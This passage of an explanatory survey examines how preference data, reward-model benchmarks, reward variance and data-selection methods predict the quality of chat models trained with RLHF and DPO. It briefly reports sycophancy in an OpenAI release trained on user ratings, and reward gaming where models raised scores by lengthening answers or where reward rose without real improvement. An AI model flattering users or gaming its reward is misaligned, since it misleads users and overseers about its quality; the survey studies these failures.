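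OpenAI would have to train otherwise identical models with and without the ratings to isolate their effect. It would need to test every combination of the changes to find out whether they were harmful only together, which means eight versions for three changes, and repeat the runs to rule out chance. Even a clear result would not transfer directly to the open datasets, which contain comparisons between two answers, usually made by people whose task was to choose, rather than ratings of single answers by users who chose to respond.

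The incident is more informative about how such problems escape detection. OpenAI did not require a test for sycophancy before a release. Results from its other automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' reaction. That reaction was a poor safeguard because OpenAI measured it partly through the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings it had just added to the training.

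## Whether quality scores predict better models, and whether data suits every model

Few developers have the compute to train a model on every candidate dataset, so they use scores that need less compute to choose between datasets, or between preference pairs within one.

### Scores that avoid a full training run

The most common score is reward accuracy on pairs held back from training. Using it means assuming that the labels on those pairs are right and that every ranking error does equal harm. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) disputes the second assumption, because some errors have little effect on training, or even help. Its variants of accuracy, which account for the harm of each error, usually predicted the trained model's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

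Pairs from the same dataset also share its shortcuts, so developers test reward models on separate benchmarks too. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factuality, mathematics and safety. About 70% of the prompts are previously unpublished questions from real users. In five of the areas, the reward model has to score one good answer above three bad ones, so guessing gets 25% right. Developers who use such a benchmark assume that a reward model that ranks these answers well will also rank well the answers that the chat model writes during training.

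Other scores rate individual pairs of answers. Developers often treat a large gap between the two answers' rewards as a sign of a clear preference. The rewards can come from a separate reward model or, as in DPO, from the model being trained. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) uses the gap in DPO's implied rewards to measure how difficult a pair is for the model. The gap is only as reliable as the model that supplies the rewards, and a difference in length can widen it as easily as a difference in quality.

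Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, divide the reward gap by a measure of how much the answers differ overall:

$$\mathrm{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}$$

Here $r_\Delta$ is the reward gap, $e_\Delta$ is the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one answer into the other, and $p_\Delta$ is the difference between the untrained model's log-probabilities for the two answers. With a reward gap of 1, the numerator is 0.23. The score is then about 0.004 if $e_\Delta$ and $p_\Delta$ add up to 59, and about 0.0005 if they add up to 459. The formula therefore gives a higher score to a pair in which one answer corrects a single mistake in the other than to a pair of unrelated answers with the same reward gap.

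DCRM counts any difference between two answers as noise unless the reward model rewards it. It also tends to favour short answers, because the number of edits cannot exceed the length of the longer answer. In Huang and Goyal's main datasets, the average edit distance was 2 to 13 times the average difference in log-probability, so edit distance largely determines DCRM's denominator.

Influence functions estimate how much one pair changes a model's results on a validation set, a group of pairs kept aside for testing. Measuring this exactly for 5,000 pairs would take 5,001 training runs, one with all the pairs and one without each of them. The usual approximation needs only gradients, which show how a small change in each of the model's parameters would change the loss:

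$$I(d) \approx \nabla_\theta L(\theta; D_{\mathrm{val}})^\top\, \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta; d)$$

The first gradient comes from the loss on the validation set and the second from the loss on pair $d$. If the product is positive, a small training step on the pair should also lower the validation loss. This simplified version assumes that the loss curves equally in every direction, which is not true of real networks. It also assumes that the validation set represents what the developer wants. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) makes use of the method's dependence on the validation set by choosing one that favours concise answers, so that the method can find training pairs with a length bias.

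### Large differences in accuracy, similar chat models

Malik and colleagues tested whether reward models' benchmark scores predict training results by using PPO to train the SFT version of Tulu 3 8B with 17 reward models. They averaged each trained model's scores on nine benchmarks. On this average, the SFT model scored 54.1 and the version trained with DPO on the Tulu 3 mixture scored 60.3.

Nine of the reward models started from a version of Tulu 3 8B and were trained on the Tulu 3 mixture, sometimes with other data added. They scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on RewardBench 2, yet every chat model trained with them averaged between 59.5 and 60.7. The best chat model was trained with a reward model that scored only 55.5. The correlation between the two scores is about −0.26, which is not distinguishable from zero with only nine reward models.

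The benchmark identified the reward models that were unfit for use, but its accuracy scores could not be used to rank the others. Three reward models that the researchers had deliberately spoiled by flipping preferences scored about 41, 22 and 6, and the chat models trained with them averaged 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0. The chat models trained with the other reward models may have performed similarly partly because the researchers tried several training settings for each reward model and reported the best checkpoint. This would hide the advantage of a reward model that works well without careful tuning.

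Ivison and colleagues had found much the same with Tulu 2 13B. They trained reward models of two sizes on either UltraFeedback alone or a mixture of UltraFeedback and five other datasets, and scored them on the original RewardBench. In the *best-of-N* test, the SFT model writes several answers to a prompt and the reward model picks one, with no further training.

| Reward model | RewardBench score | Gain from best-of-N | Average after PPO | GSM8K after PPO |
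|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | +5.8 | 62.2 | 53.0 |
| 13B, six datasets | 79.8 | +7.3 | 61.6 | 51.0 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | +10.3 | 62.8 | 58.0 |
| 70B, six datasets | 73.9 | +9.5 | 61.8 | 51.5 |

The extra data raised the smaller reward model's benchmark score by almost 19 points, but the chat model's average fell by 0.6, which is small enough that it could be due to chance. The test also put the extra data at a disadvantage, because all the PPO prompts came from UltraFeedback, the only dataset the other reward models had trained on.

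Some later experiments had worse results. *R-Align* (2026) compared two language models as judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which had similar scores on three reward model benchmarks. It used each to train a copy of Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The copy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction following, but the performance of the copy trained with RRM-32B collapsed. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised scores on Arena-Hard mainly by making answers longer, while answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. The paper concludes that this kind of weakness matters more than the RewardBench score.

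### Where accuracy does predict results

Accuracy predicts the results of best-of-N selection much better. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers from the SFT version of Tulu 3 8B on seven benchmarks. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the average quality of its choices was 0.87.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) compared how well a reward model's accuracy predicts results for best-of-N and PPO. The researchers made ten reward models by flipping different shares of the training labels, then treated each in turn as people's true preferences, giving 90 pairs of a "true" and an imperfect reward. Accuracy had a rank correlation with the quality of the results of 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. In both cases, reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different results. The exact figures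 may not carry over to ordinary training, because the reward models differed only in their flipped labels and the researchers ran PPO without the usual penalty for drift.

The strongest evidence for accuracy comes from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), which used human votes to judge the trained models. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine reward models scored them. For each reward model, the researchers paired each prompt's highest-scoring answer with another one, trained a copy of Llama on the pairs with DPO, and entered it anonymously in Chatbot Arena. Visitors cast 12,190 votes over six days.

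Of the many measures the researchers tried, a reward model's accuracy on about 16,000 earlier Arena votes best predicted the final ranking, with a reported correlation of 0.77. With nine reward models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and picking the best of many measures tends to exaggerate its strength. The chat models also differed only modestly. The best one scored 38 points above the original Llama, which corresponds to winning about 55% of votes, and four of the nine scored slightly below the original.

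Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the same ranking, so the choice of test pairs mattered as much as the decision to measure accuracy. The experiment took its earlier votes, most of its training prompts and its final verdicts from Chatbot Arena, which gave an advantage to reward models that had learned the preferences of Arena's visitors.

Two specialised benchmarks show the same benefit of a close match between benchmark and task. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained chat models with 17 reward models. The reward models' accuracy on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the trained models' results, while their accuracy on the paper's own benchmark of cultural knowledge explained more than 60%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) likewise reports that its test of individual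 users' preferences predicts best-of-N and PPO results better than general benchmarks do. In both cases, the benchmark's developers also chose the tasks it had to predict.

### Why a perfect ranking can give a weak signal

Best-of-N uses only the reward model's ranking of the answers. So did the DPO experiment by Frick and colleagues, where the reward models only chose the pairs. PPO also uses the size of the scores, so if all the likely answers score almost the same, the model being trained hardly changes.

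Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turned this into a theorem. The relevant quantity is the *reward variance*, which measures how far apart the scores of a model's own answers are:

$$\mathrm{Var}[r] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

The average is over pairs of answers $y$ and $y'$ that the chat model writes to the same prompt $x$. Suppose it writes a good and a bad answer equally often. One reward model scores them 0.9 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Both rank the answers perfectly, but the variance of the scores is 0.16 for the first and 0.0001 for the second.

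Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $\mathrm{Var}^{-1/3}$. In the example, that minimum is about 12 times as long for the second reward model. They also prove, for a simplified model that treats every answer separately, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that gets nearly every ranking wrong can be fast, as long as it scores a good answer far above everything else.

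The researchers put their reward models on a common scale before testing the theory, because multiplying all rewards by ten would raise the variance without adding information. They used ArmoRM, a public reward model, as a substitute for people's true preferences, and trained Pythia 2.8B with a reinforcement learning method similar to PPO. They trained their own reward models on different mixtures of pairs, some written by Pythia and some taken from UltraFeedback. They also compressed ArmoRM's scores to create a reward model with perfect rankings and small gaps between scores.

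| Reward model's training pairs | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from Pythia | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| All from UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| None (compressed ArmoRM) | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed version of ArmoRM improved the chat model much more slowly than less accurate reward models. After one pass over the prompts, the increase in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback answers. The negative correlation depends partly on including the compressed reward model, which developers would not build for practical use. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the increase best, with a correlation of 0.94.

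A reward model's accuracy matters more the longer training lasts. A wide spread of scores speeds up training towards whatever the reward model scores highly, even when those scores are wrong. In longer runs, the inaccurate reward models stopped helping sooner, and the true reward could start to fall.

The table also shows how an ordinary accuracy test can mislead a developer. Of the reward models trained on pairs, the one trained only on UltraFeedback ranked UltraFeedback answers most accurately and Pythia's answers least accurately. Reward models with this combination of high and low accuracy gave poor results when used to train the chat model, and they tended to overrate bad answers.

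### When the reward model and the chat model do not match

The same reward model can give clearly different scores to one chat model's answers but nearly identical scores to another's. Razin and colleagues used four public reward models, with RewardBench scores from 65.4 to 90.9, to train several Pythia and Llama 3.2 models. No single reward model was best for all of the trained models. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score gave the widest spread of rewards, but it was so inaccurate that its own reward rose without a matching increase in true reward.

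Malik and colleagues found a larger effect in the reward models that did not match Tulu 3. The table shows examples from their PPO experiment. The two right-hand columns average different sets of benchmarks, so results are comparable only within a column.

| Reward model's starting point | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu 3 mixture | 55.5 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
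| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu 3 mixture and Skywork | 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 67.1 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu 3 mixture | 69.5 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu 3 mixture and Skywork | 72.6 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score was the best at choosing among 16 answers, but using it for PPO barely raised the chat model's score from 54.1. The reward model was trained from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has the same base model as Tulu 3 8B and differs only in its later training.

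Malik and colleagues attribute the drop to the mismatch but do not establish how the mismatch causes it. The Llama-based reward models are unlikely to have caused it by misjudging Tulu's initial answers, because they chose well among the best-of-16 answers, which also came from the SFT version of Tulu 3. The cause is probably something that matters only during training, such as small differences between scores or mistakes on the new kinds of answers that the chat model learns to write. Weakening the penalty for drift did not eliminate the drop.

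The choice of preference data had a similar effect. For reward models built from Tulu 3 8B SFT, the Skywork collection gave better benchmark scores than the Tulu 3 mixture. After PPO, though, the two reward models trained only on Skywork gave averages of 57.0 and 58.5, below all nine of the matching reward models. A developer choosing by benchmark score would have picked the worse dataset for this purpose. The PPO prompts came from the Tulu 3 mixture, so the result might have been different with Skywork's prompts, and it doesn't show that Skywork is worse in general. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model and prompts, rather than download the reward model itself.

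DPO has a similar problem because it trains a model directly on recorded answers. Huang and Goyal built preference pairs for the UltraFeedback prompts, using answers from different models, and tested the trained models on AlpacaEval. Training on pairs of its own answers raised Llama 2 7B Chat's length-controlled win rate from 12.6% to 22.4%. Pairs written entirely by Gemma 2 9B or entirely by Mistral 7B raised it to between 15% and 16%, and pairs with one answer from each raised it to 14.1%. However, Llama 3.2 1B did slightly better on this test with Gemma's pairs (24.6%) than with its own (22.8%).

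Across these and similar datasets, DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with the gain on AlpacaEval, compared with 0.43 for the reward gap alone. It accounted for about 35% of the variation, compared with 18%. Some of that advantage may reflect the source of the answers, because a model's own answers tend to be close together by DCRM's measures. But when Huang and Goyal kept the source the same and re-paired existing answers to maximise DCRM, Llama 3.2 1B improved with all three sources they tried.

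On-policy pairs take more work than a downloaded dataset because someone has to generate and label new answers for each model. Fully online methods repeat this throughout training. Pan and colleagues describe how a developer can reduce the work by generating one batch of answers in advance and mixing it with existing off-policy data. A developer can also train on the two kinds of data in turn. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) notes that researchers rarely put the off-policy data last, probably because that would bring back the mismatch that on-policy data is meant to reduce.

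### Pairs that may suit one model and not another

When Djuhera and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen on five datasets, the datasets ranked almost the same for both models. The value of a single preference pair may vary more between models. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* that a pair can help one model and harm another, so its quality depends partly on the model being trained.

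The researchers first calculated the influence of 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs on two small models, Qwen3 0.6B and Llama 3.2 1B, and divided the pairs by influence into three equal groups. Further training on the low-influence pairs made the models worse at separating chosen from rejected answers in a test set. High-influence pairs lowered the test loss at first and then raised it, a sign of overfitting. Only the middle group improved the models steadily. The researchers suggest that the validation labels are subjective, so a pair that matches them very closely may teach the model their peculiarities. The test set had only 300 pairs, all from the same dataset, so it could show which pairs teach UltraFeedback's preferences but not which ones improve answers.

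Calculating influence for 5,000 pairs took about ten hours on the Llama model. The researchers therefore replaced it with two measures that took five minutes to compute: the reward gap implied by the model's own DPO training, and the difference in loss between the model and a copy trained on the validation set. They kept the pairs that fell in the middle range on both measures. These selections overlapped 70% to 78% with those from the full calculation.

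In their main experiment, they trained larger models with DPO on different selections from UltraFeedback. The table shows length-controlled win rates over the SFT model on AlpacaEval. Each selection contains 64% of the pairs, except the one in the last row, which contains the pairs that the new method rejected.

| Training pairs | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 78.4% | 63.9% |
| Random selection | 75.9% | 64.1% |
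| Selected by GPT-4 scores | 81.1% | 63.8% |
| Selected by an external reward model | 83.8% | 69.4% |
| Selected for the model being trained | 87.1% | 71.5% |
| Rejected by the model-specific method | 61.2% | 58.3% |

Unlike most of the cleaning experiments, this one includes a random selection of the same size, so training on fewer pairs cannot explain the gains. But most of the benefit did not require tailoring the data to the model. Selecting pairs with the external reward model, whose scores do not depend on the model being trained, achieved roughly 60% to 70% of the improvement over training on the full dataset.

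The evidence that some pairs are harmful is weaker. Even models trained on the rejected pairs beat the SFT version on AlpacaEval, so on average those pairs were less useful rather than harmful. Part of the evidence that a pair's value depends on the model is that the selections for different models overlapped more within the Pythia family than between families. This is consistent with the claim, but selections can also differ because many pairs are about equally good. Training each model on the pairs selected for another would test the claim more directly.

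### Random selection as a competitor

*Active selection* aims to save money by labelling only the pairs from which a model would learn most. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested it in online DPO, where the model writes new answers throughout training and a judge labels them. The paper compared random selection with an active method that picked the prompts on which the model's answers were most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest gap in implied reward.

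Active selection gave no consistent improvement in win rate over random selection when four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters were trained on prompts from HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. The judges ranged from a small, weak reward model to OpenAI's GPT-5. With GPT-5 mini as the judge, active selection did worse than random selection for Qwen3 1.7B. Each cycle of selection and training also took about 20 times as long with active selection.

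This result is compatible with the gains from model-specific selection. Zhang and colleagues chose among existing pairs written by other models, some of which suited the trained model poorly. In online DPO, the model being trained writes every candidate answer, so even random selection avoids that mismatch. The two methods also select different pairs, since active selection favours extreme values and the influence-based method discards them. Oh and colleagues tested only one active method, so another might do better.

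Active selection had one clear advantage that was not visible in win rates, which was that it preserved Gemma 2B's accuracy on standard benchmarks. When the model trained on harmlessness prompts with random selection, its average accuracy on seven benchmarks fell by 10 to 12 points with two of the judges. The results varied widely between runs, which suggests that only some runs collapsed. With active selection, accuracy stayed within half a point of its starting level. The differences were much smaller for the more robust Qwen and Llama models.

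The weak judge also made some failed runs look successful. When it compared models trained with it to the SFT version, they often won more than 90% of the time, but their benchmark accuracy could fall by more than 10 points.
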